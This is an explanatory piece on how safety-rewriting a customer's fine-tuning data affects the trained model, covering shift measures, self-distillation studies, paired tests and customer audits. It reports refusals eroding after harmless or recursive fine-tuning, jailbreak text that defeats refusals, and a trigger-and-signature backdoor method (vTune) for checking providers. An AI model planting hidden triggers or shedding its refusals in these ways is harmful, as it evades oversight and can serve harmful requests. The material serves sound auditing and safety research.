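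Pretraining provides more direct evidence. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which filtering toxic text from training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. In its own experiments, adding text from 4chan helped models form a clearer internal representation of toxicity. The models were more toxic at first, but after the researchers steered them away from toxicity, they were less toxic than models trained only on clean data. A model can evidently learn something useful from text it should not imitate, though the effects could differ in fine-tuning, which uses far less data.

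The argument for other kinds of sensitive data rests more on what the task requires than on measured losses. A security company may train a model to find flaws in code. If the rewriter repairs a flaw but keeps the label "vulnerable", the model learns to label safe code as vulnerable. Rewriting can also accidentally break code. When Jiang and colleagues removed personal information from 479 software repositories, their rewriter sometimes replaced a variable name with a placeholder. Such errors were fairly rare, and tools that analyse code without running it can often detect them.

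Clinical records contain distressing statements that a doctor must not miss. If a rewriter changes "She has been saving up her tablets" to "She is finding things difficult", the label "urgent" no longer fits. A rewriter can also change numbers it should keep. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, the rewriter removed 99% of personal details such as identity numbers, but about a fifth of the numbers it changed were harmless, such as scientific measurements. In a medical record, such a number could be a test result.

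Legal work often depends on exact wording. A witness statement has to repeat a threat as the witness heard it, and changing "must" to "should" in a contract can turn a duty into a recommendation. A novelist needs a model that can write convincing villains. If the rewriter makes murderers apologise for their crimes, the stories may still be fluent, but they won't be what the novelist wanted.

Minority dialects pose a different problem because text written in them may contain nothing harmful. Ferrara and colleagues counted slang and dialect grammar as informal language, and only about half of the informal sentences stayed informal after paraphrasing. A customer who wants a model to understand or write a dialect would have reason to worry, although this figure doesn't measure the loss of dialect itself.

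*AraDetox* (2026), a collection of detoxified posts in several Arabic dialects, shows that rewriting can work reasonably well across dialects. Human raters judged that 86% to 93% of the rewrites kept the meaning. They also rated whether the offence was gone and whether the rewriter had added anything. They did not rate whether the rewrites kept the dialect, so a rewrite that turned a local dialect into standard Arabic could still pass all three tests.

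### How a few errors can spoil one class

Even a fairly good checker can leave a serious problem in a small part of the data. Suppose a provider rewrites 10,000 examples and 3% of the rewrites are wrong. Its checker catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the good rewrites.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrites | 9,215 | 485 | 9,700 |
| Wrong rewrites | 60 | 240 | 300 |
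| Total | 9,275 | 725 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,275 accepted examples, 60 are wrong, or about 0.65%. These errors are a bigger problem when they are concentrated in one class than when they are spread evenly, and they can be concentrated because rewriters tend to repeat the same mistake, such as softening threats. If 40 of the errors fall in a class with 200 accepted examples, a fifth of that class is wrong.

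The trained model's overall accuracy might barely change. If the forum's test set contains the same small share of threats, the model could miss many of them and still get an excellent average score.

The result also depends heavily on the rewriter. If 30% of the rewrites were wrong and the checker stayed the same, it would accept 7,250 examples, of which 600, or more than 8%, would be wrong. A real checker may also catch fewer than 80% of the wrong rewrites, since the embedding check that Frias tested caught none of the broken ones.

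Two-thirds of the 725 rejected rewrites are good, and dropping all 725 could leave a small class with too few examples. The provider can keep the original examples where they are harmless.

A random audit of the whole dataset is likely to miss the damaged class. Reviewers who read 100 of the 9,275 accepted examples have about a 52% chance of seeing no errors. If they read just 20 of the 200 examples in the damaged class, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. A provider should therefore sample every class separately and read all the examples in the smallest ones.

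## Measuring how far the dataset has shifted

Even if every rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, the dataset as a whole can change. Replies may get longer, slang may disappear, and hundreds of answers may start with the same sentence. Researchers call this kind of difference between two collections of text a distribution shift. Whether a shift does any harm depends partly on what the provider compares the rewritten data with.

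### Two distances

The provider can compare the rewritten data with the text the customer's model will handle in use. If they differ widely, the model is training on the wrong kind of text. The provider can also compare the rewritten data with what the base model would write anyway. If that gap is large, training has to change the model more, and the model may lose more of its earlier abilities, including its ability to refuse harmful requests. Rewriting often moves text away from the customer's style and towards the base model's, which widens the first gap and narrows the second.

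Suppose the heating company wants a model that reads its engineers' old job notes and writes new ones. The engineers describe a broken part as "u/s", short for unserviceable, 60% of the time and as "faulty" the other 40%. The base model would write "u/s" 5% of the time. After a rewriter tidies the notes, "u/s" appears 10% of the time.

The usual way to put a number on such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

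KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two sources give to each option x. The result is 0 if the sources match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the job notes, the results are:

| Training data | KL(text in use ‖ data) | KL(data ‖ base model) |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0 | 1.14 |
| Rewritten notes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

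The rewritten notes are almost what the base model would have written, but they no longer look like the company's. That's fine if the company only needs correct diagnoses, but not if the model has to understand "u/s". Swapping P and Q in the first column changes the KL figure from 0.75 to 0.55, so a provider that reports KL should state the direction.

Measuring how far the rewritten dataset is from the text the customer actually uses requires some text that the rewriter hasn't touched. The simplest source is a random tenth of the customer's file, set aside before rewriting starts. Recent text from the customer's live system would be better, if the customer agrees to share it, because the uploaded file may be years old.

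### Measures a provider can run

Job notes contain far more than two words, and nobody can list every possible sentence with its probability. One practical measure is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token under the base model:

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | prompt and all earlier tokens)

Suppose the base model gives the three tokens of an engineer's note probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The NLL is 2.30. If the rewritten note has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the NLL is 0.58. Perplexity, which CTRL is designed to lower, is the exponential of the NLL, so it falls from 10 to 1.8.

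The provider can calculate NLL before training, with a single pass of the base model over the data. It should divide the total by the number of tokens, as here, because a plain sum makes long rewrites look further from the model than they are. A low NLL doesn't mean that a rewrite is correct, since a bland, wrong sentence can be very predictable.

After training, the provider can measure how far the model itself has moved. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a paper on teaching models to admit ignorance, does this by comparing the two models' predictions for every token in a set of texts:

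KL(base ‖ trained) = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₓ P_base(x | earlier tokens) × log [P_base(x | earlier tokens) ÷ P_trained(x | earlier tokens)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and x runs over every token the model could produce next.

A classifier can compare the datasets without any language model's probabilities. The provider mixes equal numbers of original and rewritten examples, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on held-out pairs. The separation score is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy on those pairs. An accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing, scores 0, and 75% scores 0.5. Both versions of an example should go into the same set, either training or test, or what the classifier learned about the subject matter can distort the result.

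Accuracy alone can be misleading. A rewriter that ends every reply with "Stay safe!" would push it close to 100%, although software could delete the phrase in seconds. Errors confined to one small class would leave it close to 50%, so the provider should also run the test on each class separately.

Length and diversity take even less compute to measure. The provider can compare the average number of tokens per response, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, and the most common openings. Length can matter a lot for models that reason step by step before answering. In one experiment, training Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. A safety rewriter with a tight output limit could do similar damage to a customer's model if the original responses included reasoning.

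Refusals are an extreme case of low diversity. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of the answers to harmless requests but over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

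This matters to a provider whose rewriter turns harmful responses into refusals, because models seem to forget stock refusals easily. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests, then trained it further on 10,000 harmless examples. When the harmful requests were paired with stock refusals, the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 42% to 80% during the further training. Responses that explained what was wrong with each request lasted better, but the share still rose from 35% to 61%.

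### Self-distillation fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that a shift can help comes from a method in which the model rewrites the customer's responses in its own style before learning from them. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call it self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. It has four steps:

1. Show the base model the prompt and the original response, labelled as a reference answer.
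2. Ask it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide.
3. Check the result. For maths problems, software compares the final answers.
4. Train on the new response if it passes, and on the original if it doesn't.

The instruction doesn't mention safety, and the training data was ordinary maths, code and general instructions, so any safety benefit had to come from the change of style rather than from removing harmful content.

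The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each dataset twice, once with the original responses and once with the rewritten ones, and counted how many AdvBench requests it answered safely. They repeated the test after adding text that attackers use to defeat refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe responses to 99.8% of the plain requests and 88.9% of those with the added text. The table shows the percentages after fine-tuning.

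| Training data | Plain requests: original | Plain requests: rewritten | Attacks: original | Attacks: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (software commands) | 98.3 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.7 | 97.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca (general) | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly (general) | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| LIMA (general) | 81.4 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 |
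| OpenHermes (general) | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |

Rewriting helped on all seven datasets, most of all on the general instructions. After training on the rewritten GSM8K data, the model gave safe responses to 87.12% of plain requests, compared with 82.12% after training on the original data. That recovered only 5 of the nearly 18 percentage points lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Maths accuracy rose from 29.4% before fine-tuning to 31.9% with the original solutions and 34.4% with the rewritten ones.

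The model also kept its general usefulness when trained on the rewritten solutions. Its AlpacaEval score was 66% before fine-tuning, 23% after training on the original GSM8K solutions and 67% after training on the rewritten ones. The score probably dropped with the original solutions because they are terse and taught the model to be terse about everything.

The safety scores come from a keyword search, which can misjudge a model that has learned to give unusual answers. For example, the forum's tuned classifier might reply "threat" to a request for bomb instructions, which neither refuses the request nor provides the instructions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that tuning for multiple-choice or yes/no tasks can leave a model unable to write coherent free text, and that harmless fine-tuning can appear to raise or lower safety depending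 on the safety test. It recommends measuring the perplexity of the model's answers alongside their safety.

Yang and colleagues also mixed original and rewritten responses in different proportions. As the share of rewritten responses rose, the tuned model's answers stayed closer to those it gave before tuning, and it did better on maths, safety and open-ended questions. They concluded that a smaller shift causes less forgetting. But they measured the shift by comparing answers to AdvBench requests, which they also used to score safety. A model that stops refusing those requests almost inevitably gives different answers, so the link between shift and safety is partly circular.

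### Does a larger shift cause more forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, avoided this circularity by measuring the shift on the new task and the forgetting on other tasks. Most of their detailed tests used a small image-recognition network that they could train many times. It learned to tell even digits from odd ones by naming any digit of the right kind, so "0" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. It had also learned to recognise clothes. They then trained it further on digits alone and checked how much it forgot about clothes.

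The KL divergence between the original and tuned networks, measured on the digits, predicted the forgetting well, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The size of the weight changes predicted it poorly, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. In language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

The researchers then chose training labels that were all correct but as close as possible to what the network was already likely to output. The network forgot less with these labels than with arbitrary correct ones or after reinforcement learning. This closely resembles a meaning-preserving rewrite, which also changes only which correct answer the model learns. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the labels deliberately. They don't know why a larger shift causes more forgetting, and they didn't test the largest models.

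None of this work measured refusals, but *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats their loss after harmless fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting too.

There is also a mathematical argument for the link. *TMS* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce forgetting, proves a limit on how much a model's average score can change on a set of test prompts, if scores run from 0 to 1:

|change in score| ≤ √(2 × KL)

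The KL divergence is measured over whole responses to those test prompts. At 0.02 nats, the score can change by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats, the limit reaches 1, so the formula no longer rules out any change in the score. The divergence for a response of a few hundred tokens can easily exceed 0.5 nats, so a provider can't use the formula to promise a customer that little has changed.

Koh, Lee and colleagues ran a larger test on language models in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on samples from 23 public datasets, 18 mathematical and the rest code or general instructions. Each sample had 2.5 million tokens of responses. For each tuned model, they measured the KL divergence from the original model and the average change in score on five tests of science, general knowledge and coding.

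The bigger the shift, the more the model forgot, with a Spearman correlation of −0.85 between shift and score. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the models by shift put them in exactly the reverse order of their scores. But the datasets also differed in many other ways. For example, ten of them contained long chains of reasoning, which the small model may have struggled with for reasons unrelated to shift.

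The researchers therefore made three versions of the responses to one collection of maths problems: the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, only R1's final solutions, and the small model's own correct solutions. The versions closer to the small model's style led to better maths scores and less forgetting of maths and coding. The versions still differed in length, so style may not explain the whole effect.

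### SynthSelf: using a slightly larger relative

Small models are bad at rewriting their own training data, though a model is the natural choice to rewrite its own data if text in its own style is best. Koh and colleagues found that small models' own rewrites had the right answer only 60% of the time on average, and that 8.2% of them dropped the reasoning. A provider that trained on these rewrites without checking them would teach the customer's model many wrong answers.

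Their method, SynthSelf, uses a larger model from the same family as the rewriter. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and used the 7- and 14-billion versions as rewriters. The rewriter has to put each response in its own words while keeping the final answer and the format. Software then discards any rewrite whose answer doesn't match the original.

To choose a rewriter, the provider measures the NLL of each candidate's rewrites under the model it is about to train. It picks the candidate with the lowest NLL, provided that the candidate's rewrites have a lower NLL than the original responses and are more accurate than the model's own rewrites. The table compares four candidates on chemistry questions and on tool use, which involves choosing the right software command for a request.

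| Rewriter | NLL, chemistry | NLL, tool use | Correct, chemistry | Correct, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.650 | 99.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.033 | 0.666 | 99.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.440 | 0.873 | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.245 | 0.812 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The two Qwen2.5 models stayed closest to the models being trained. Qwen3.5-27B was the furthest of the four, although it comes from the same company. Models from one company don't necessarily share a style, so a provider should measure the NLL rather than assume it. A closely related model may also pass on unwanted traits more easily than an unrelated one.

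The closer rewriters made many more mistakes on tool use, and SynthSelf discarded about 17% of those examples. Discarding them also shifts the dataset if the rewriter fails mostly on one kind of request. Keeping the original responses, as Yang and colleagues do, would avoid this but would leave some text in an unfamiliar style.

SynthSelf modestly reduced forgetting. Across 14 tests of existing abilities, the models averaged 42.8 before fine-tuning, 40.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 41.7 or 41.8 after SynthSelf, depending on the rewriter. None of the tests measured refusals, so the evidence that the approach protects safety still comes mainly from the older work on self-distillation.

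*ThinkSafe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety examples. The model being trained writes its own responses to harmful requests, and a guard model discards the unsafe ones. Using responses from a larger teacher model could pull the model towards the teacher's style, which adds to the KL divergence. A provider that mixes safety examples into a customer's data could also have the model being trained write the responses, then filter them with a guard model.

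### Two methods called SDFT

"SDFT" can refer to more than one method, so a customer whose provider uses it should ask which one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave the name self-distillation fine-tuning to a different method. Koh and colleagues use the abbreviation for that method, as do newer papers such as *iSDFT* (2026).

The 2026 method never produces a rewritten dataset. During training, one copy of the model answers each prompt without access to the customer's response. A second copy, which is given that response, computes probabilities for every token of the first copy's answer. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

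This method uses much the same idea as the 2024 one. On a tool-use task, a model after ordinary fine-tuning was 1.26 nats from the base model, while the copy that could see the customer's responses was 0.68 nats away and got every answer right. But the method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needs a capable model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

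With the 2024 method, the provider can show the customer each original response next to its rewrite. The 2026 method produces no rewrites, although the customer's words still reach the model only through another copy's interpretation of them. The customer would therefore have to judge the result from the finished model or from the provider's measurements of how much the model changed.

### When a smaller shift doesn't help

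Training a model on text in its own words does not always reduce forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which four models rephrased documents containing new facts and then trained on their own versions. Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 85.5 to 75.5 when it trained on invented news articles, but to 49.9 when it trained on its own rephrasings instead. Rephrasing limited the loss for Qwen2.5-3B, whose coding score fell from 71.1 to 56.1 with the originals but only to 67.1 with the rephrasings.

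These were whole documents rather than pairs of prompts and responses, so the results may not apply to a customer's support chats. But they show that a provider can't assume the benefit will hold for a new model or a new kind of data.

Perplexity is also a rough guide to how well a model's safety will survive further training. Zhang and colleagues used the original model to measure the perplexity of each tuned model's answers to harmful requests, then compared it with how much more harmful the answers became after further training. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of their three setups, but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. Below a perplexity of about 3, further reductions brought little benefit. They suggest using the measure to screen options before a safety test, which seems about right.

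Repeatedly training models on their own outputs can also erode their refusals of harmful requests. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) trained each model on the outputs of the one before it. Over many rounds, models that initially refused harmful requests gradually came to comply with many of them, even though the material added in each round was harmless. Most of the experiments trained on the models' answers to harmful requests. With harmless prompts instead, a selected set had this effect but randomly chosen ones did not.

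Yang and colleagues rewrote their data only once, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. It matters for a customer who retrains every month. If the provider rewrites each month's data with the previous month's tuned model, that model's output becomes part of the next one's training data. The KL divergence from the previous month's model could then be small every time while the total distance from the original base model kept growing. The provider should measure each new model against the original base model, and use that model or another fixed one as the rewriter.

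## Testing the trained model for lost performance

Measures such as KL divergence show how much rewriting changed a dataset, but not whether the customer's model will perform worse. To find out, the provider has to train a second model on the original data and compare the two. A customer who has only the finished model has to rely on weaker tests.

### The paired training test

The provider's test has four steps:

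1. Set aside part of the customer's file before the rewriter touches it.
2. Train one model on the remaining original examples and another on the rewritten versions. Use the same base model, settings, number of training steps and random seed.
3. Give the held-out prompts to the base model and both trained models, exactly as the customer wrote them, and score the answers against the customer's own labels or responses.
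4. Run the same safety tests on all three models, including harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Some held-out responses may contain the content that the rewriter is meant to remove. If a held-out reply from the heating company diagnoses a fault and explains how to bypass a gas valve, the provider should score the diagnosis and the bypass separately, so that a model doesn't lose marks for leaving out the bypass.

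The test roughly doubles the GPU time needed for training. In the experiments for *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, training a 3-billion-parameter model took 5.5 hours of GPU time on the original data and 5.8 on the rewritten data. A provider with many customers could run the test on a sample of jobs. Providers should not give users access to the model trained on the original data, which may comply with harmful requests.

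A further model, trained with the flagged examples deleted, would show whether rewriting is worth the trouble.

### Retained gain

A simple way to express the result is the retained gain, the share of the original improvement that survives rewriting:

retained gain = (score with rewritten data − base score) ÷ (score with original data − base score)

Suppose the forum's base model labels 60% of held-out comments correctly. Training on the original data raises this to 80%, and training on the rewritten data raises it to 77%. The retained gain is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%, so the 3-point drop means the forum has lost 15% of the improvement it paid for.

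### A rewriter trained to preserve answers

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* reports all the scores needed for this calculation. Its rewriter is a copy of the base model with an adapter, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. For each problem, the rewriter sees the original solution and writes ten new versions. Each version earns

reward = task × (1 + λ₁ × fit + λ₂ × diversity)

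where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two parts.

The task check gives a score of 0 or 1. Software first compares the final answer with the original's. If they match, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges whether the reasoning is sound. A version that fails either step receives no reward, however natural it sounds.

A version's fit score is higher when the base model would be more likely to write it after seeing only the question. This matters because a model shown a solution and told to rewrite it may produce stilted text that it wouldn't otherwise write. The diversity score is higher when a version differs more in meaning from the other correct ones, which discourages the rewriter from using one template for everything.

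Once trained, the rewriter produces one version of each solution, and the original replaces any version that fails the task check.

The researchers compared this method with self-distillation, in which the base model rewrites each solution without special training, and with *Mind the Gap*, which rewrites only the problems that the model can't solve alone. They trained the models on 50,000 problems, then tested them on five sets of maths problems and three general exams with the maths removed. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and the retained gains calculated from those scores.

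| Training data | Llama: maths | Llama: retained gain | Llama: general | Mistral: maths | Mistral: retained gain | Mistral: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.90 | – | 45.21 | 10.61 | – | 40.53 |
| Original | 21.81 | 100% | 37.26 | 15.37 | 100% | 32.76 |
| Self-distillation | 19.84 | 32% | 40.32 | 13.77 | 66% | 35.36 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 20.30 | 48% | 40.44 | 14.60 | 84% | 34.43 |
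| Trained rewriter | 21.12 | 76% | 43.17 | 16.47 | 123% | 37.55 |

Training Llama on the original solutions raised its maths score by 2.9 points but lowered its general ability score by 8.0. Self-distillation and *Mind the Gap* reduced the general ability drop to 4.9 and 4.8 points, but also removed at least half of the maths gain. The trained rewriter kept most of the maths gain, and general ability fell by only 2.0 points. On Mistral, the trained rewriter led to a higher maths score than the original solutions did, and general ability fell by 3.0 points instead of 7.8.

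The share of the gain that one model retains doesn't reliably predict the share another will retain. In *Mind the Gap*, Mistral retained 84% of the gain, Llama-3.2-3B 48% and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B 17%.

Small gains also make the percentage unstable. One of the five maths tests seems to have only 40 questions, since its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. If the trained rewriter's Llama model had answered one more question correctly on that test, its retained gain would have been 93% instead of 76%. The researchers repeated the Llama experiment with several random seeds, and the averages from those runs give the trained rewriter a retained gain of 95%, plus or minus roughly 16 points. Self-distillation and *Mind the Gap* hardly changed, at 35% and 49%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the figure of 76%.

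### How far this applies to safety rewriting

The researchers rewrote these solutions to reduce forgetting, not to remove unsafe content, so they could use the original whenever a rewrite failed. About a quarter of the trained rewriter's versions for Llama failed the task check. When the researchers dropped those examples instead of restoring the originals, the maths score fell to 20.30, which kept 48% of the gain. A safety rewriter that drops its failures could lose a similar share of the gain, especially if it fails mostly on difficult examples.

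Maths answers are also easier to check than a boiler diagnosis. Even in the maths experiments, nobody compared DeepSeek's judgements of the reasoning with those of human experts.

A provider that reports only the pass rate on the task check can rank a worse rewriter above a better one. The researchers trained one rewriter with only that check as its reward. It passed 78% of the time, against 75% for the full version, but its retained gain was lower, at 40%.

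The most encouraging evidence comes from using the maths-trained rewriter on other subjects. It rewrote medical exam answers for the same Llama model, and training on them raised accuracy on new medical questions from 50.2% to 63.9%. Training on the original answers raised it to 64.8%, so rewriting preserved 94% of the gain. For logic problems, the figure was 99%. These gains were much larger than those in maths, so chance affects the percentages less.

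The results suggest that rewording responses need not reduce the model's performance much when the right answer stays the same. They don't show how much performance the model loses when rewriting removes something the customer wanted it to learn. The general exams also don't measure refusals. The paper recommends testing refusals before and after training, but doesn't report doing so.

### When retained gain breaks down

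The retained-gain formula gives a meaningless result when the original data makes the model worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 15.41 on maths before training, 11.39 after training on the original solutions and 19.14 after training on the rewritten ones. Its retained gain is −93%, although rewriting clearly helped. A small original gain can also inflate the percentage, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 1.56 points from the original data and 8.66 from the rewritten data, a retained gain of 555%. A provider should therefore always report the underlying scores, and leave out the percentage when the original gain is close to zero or negative.

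The training settings can also make rewriting look better than it is. When the researchers used a training method that gives less weight to words the model finds unlikely, the same original solutions raised Llama from 15.41 to 22.54, and the rewritten ones raised it to 24.05. Rewriting still helped, but most of the improvement was possible without it. A provider should look for settings that suit the original data before it credits its rewriter.

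Rewriting can also leave little of a customer's text. In these results, only 10% of Llama's training solutions were originals. Another 56% were the model's own correct answers, and it wrote the remaining 34% after seeing the original solutions.

### Deciding whether a loss is real

Suppose the forum has 500 held-out comments. The model trained on the original data labels 400 correctly. The model trained on the rewritten data gets 30 of those wrong, but gets 15 right that the first model got wrong. Its total is 385, a net loss of 3 percentage points.

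McNemar's test uses only the 45 comments on which one model was right and the other wrong. If rewriting made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss:

p = 2 × P(at most 15 heads in 45 tosses) ≈ 0.036

A split this uneven would therefore happen by chance about 3.6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the loss is statistically significant. The standard error of the loss is

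√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where n is the number of test examples. Here it is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the scores of 60% and 80% were exact, the retained gain could be anywhere from 72% to 98%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons like this because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If the provider compared 80% with 77% as if they came from separate sets of comments, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points and the 3-point loss would look like noise.

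The test shows that these two models differ, but not that rewriting is the reason. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Both score 60%, but only 20% of their predictions overlap. The provider should therefore train on the original data at least twice and compare those models with each other. If they also differ by 15 comments, rewriting may have had no effect. Several runs on each version of the data would be better.

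Such a comparison is a null test, since there is no real effect to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one to check its measurements. It also cites research finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the forum's true standard error were twice the calculated one, the 3-point loss would no longer be significant.

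A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that rewriting is harmless. If the test has only 100 comments, with 6 lost and 3 gained, the net loss is again 3 points, but p is 0.51 and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 3. The provider should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and approve the rewritten data only if the interval includes no larger loss. With a limit of 2 points, the forum's model fails even on 500 comments.

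### Looking at subgroups

A customer can withhold test examples from the upload, then score the finished model on them separately by class, topic, dialect or level of sensitivity. In the forum's case, suppose that 25 of the 500 held-out comments are threats, that the model trained on the original data would have recognised 20 of them, and that 12 of the 30 losses are threats. The overall loss is still 3 points, but the finished model recognises only 8 of the 25 threats, or 32%, while accuracy on the other 475 comments falls from 80.0% to 79.4%.

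Tests on very small groups can't show much. If a group has five examples and the model gets all five wrong after rewriting, p is 0.0625. With six, p is 0.031. Testing many groups also produces some bad results by chance, so a provider that tests ten groups should require p below 0.005 in each. Twelve threats lost and none gained would be well below that threshold, at 0.0005.

The forum can't do this calculation because it doesn't have the model trained on the original data. It sees only 32% for threats and 79% for everything else, and that gap might exist because threats are harder to recognise.

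### Training an open model for comparison

The forum can estimate what a model should learn from its data by training an open model on the untouched file. Suppose this model recognises 76% of threats and labels 78% of other comments correctly. The provider's model is then one point better on other comments but 44 points worse on threats. That pattern is a much better clue to rewriting than a difference in overall accuracy, which could arise because one model is more capable.

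This still doesn't prove that the provider rewrote the data, because its base model may have had stronger safety training, which could make it reluctant to label violent text. The forum should test both base models on the same comments before training. It could also soften the threats in a copy of its own file and train the open model on that copy. If the open model then fails in the same way as the provider's, rewriting becomes a more plausible explanation.

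The comparison is most convincing when the provider fine-tunes an open model, because the customer can start from the same weights. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes statistical tests of whether an endpoint's outputs match a reference model's. But two training runs on the same unaltered data also produce different models, so the customer would need several runs of its own to see whether the provider's model differs from them more than they differ from each other.

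Customers should run these tests soon after training, because a provider may later change the model behind the endpoint. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a way to detect such changes that uses few tokens. The method finds prompts whose output is strongly affected by even a tiny change to the model, then repeats them over time. This can distinguish a later update from a problem present from the start.

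### Planting marker phrases

A customer can also put harmless marker phrases in the training data and check whether the model learned them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) introduces vTune, a method for catching providers that charge for fine-tuning without doing it. The customer adds an unusual trigger phrase to the end of some prompts and an unrelated signature phrase to the start of their responses. After training, the customer sends prompts with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears in the responses.

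The method worked with fewer than 1% of the examples marked, and it worked on closed models such as GPT-4. The probability of getting the results by chance was around 10⁻⁴⁰. The signature never appeared in responses to 100 prompts without the trigger, so the markers shouldn't bother ordinary users.

The forum could look for rewriting by placing some markers in ordinary comments and others in threats. For example, the prompt for one threat might end with "copper ladder, ninth harbour", and its response might be "violet anchor. threat". If a rewriter replaces the whole response, the model is never trained on "violet anchor" and can't learn it.

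Suppose the forum uses 20 marker pairs in ordinary comments and 20 in threats, and later recovers 16 of the ordinary signatures but only 5 of the threat signatures. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.001. The forum should assign the pairs to the two groups at random, so that neither group happens to get the more memorable phrases. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses the same kind of randomisation to limit false alarms.

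The signature should appear only in the response, not in the prompt. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in responses. If the prompt also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and couldn't recall it later, even after many repetitions, but if the code was hidden from the prompt, recall could become reliable.

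Other markers in the dataset also affect the result. With one small model, codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when the dataset also contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but no trace when every code appeared only twice. Codes placed late in training also left a stronger trace than earlier ones. The forum should use the same number of copies in both groups and spread them throughout the file, although the provider may reorder it.

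The number of copies needed to recover planted text depends on the model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data at six levels of repetition. They recovered at least half of these items from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B at 10 copies, but from Gemma-3-1B only at 50. They recovered less than half at every level from VaultGemma-1B, whose developers pretrained it with a privacy-protecting method.

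The forum should also hold back some marker pairs and test the model on them, to see how often a signature appears by chance. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) uses such a comparison to control false alarms. Its method marks text with invisible Unicode characters, and it detected 96.7% of the cases where a model had trained on marked text, with no false alarms. A rewriter that generates new text would probably drop these characters, but ordinary data cleaning might too. Comparing the two groups helps because cleaning should affect both equally.

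*STAMP Your Content* (2025) suggests a way to avoid odd phrases. A data owner makes several rephrasings of each text, publishes one and keeps the others private. The published version should then be more predictable than the private ones to a model trained on it. The forum could upload one version of each comment and check for this difference separately in its threats and its ordinary comments. But the test needs the model's perplexity on each version, and not every endpoint provides the probabilities needed to calculate it.

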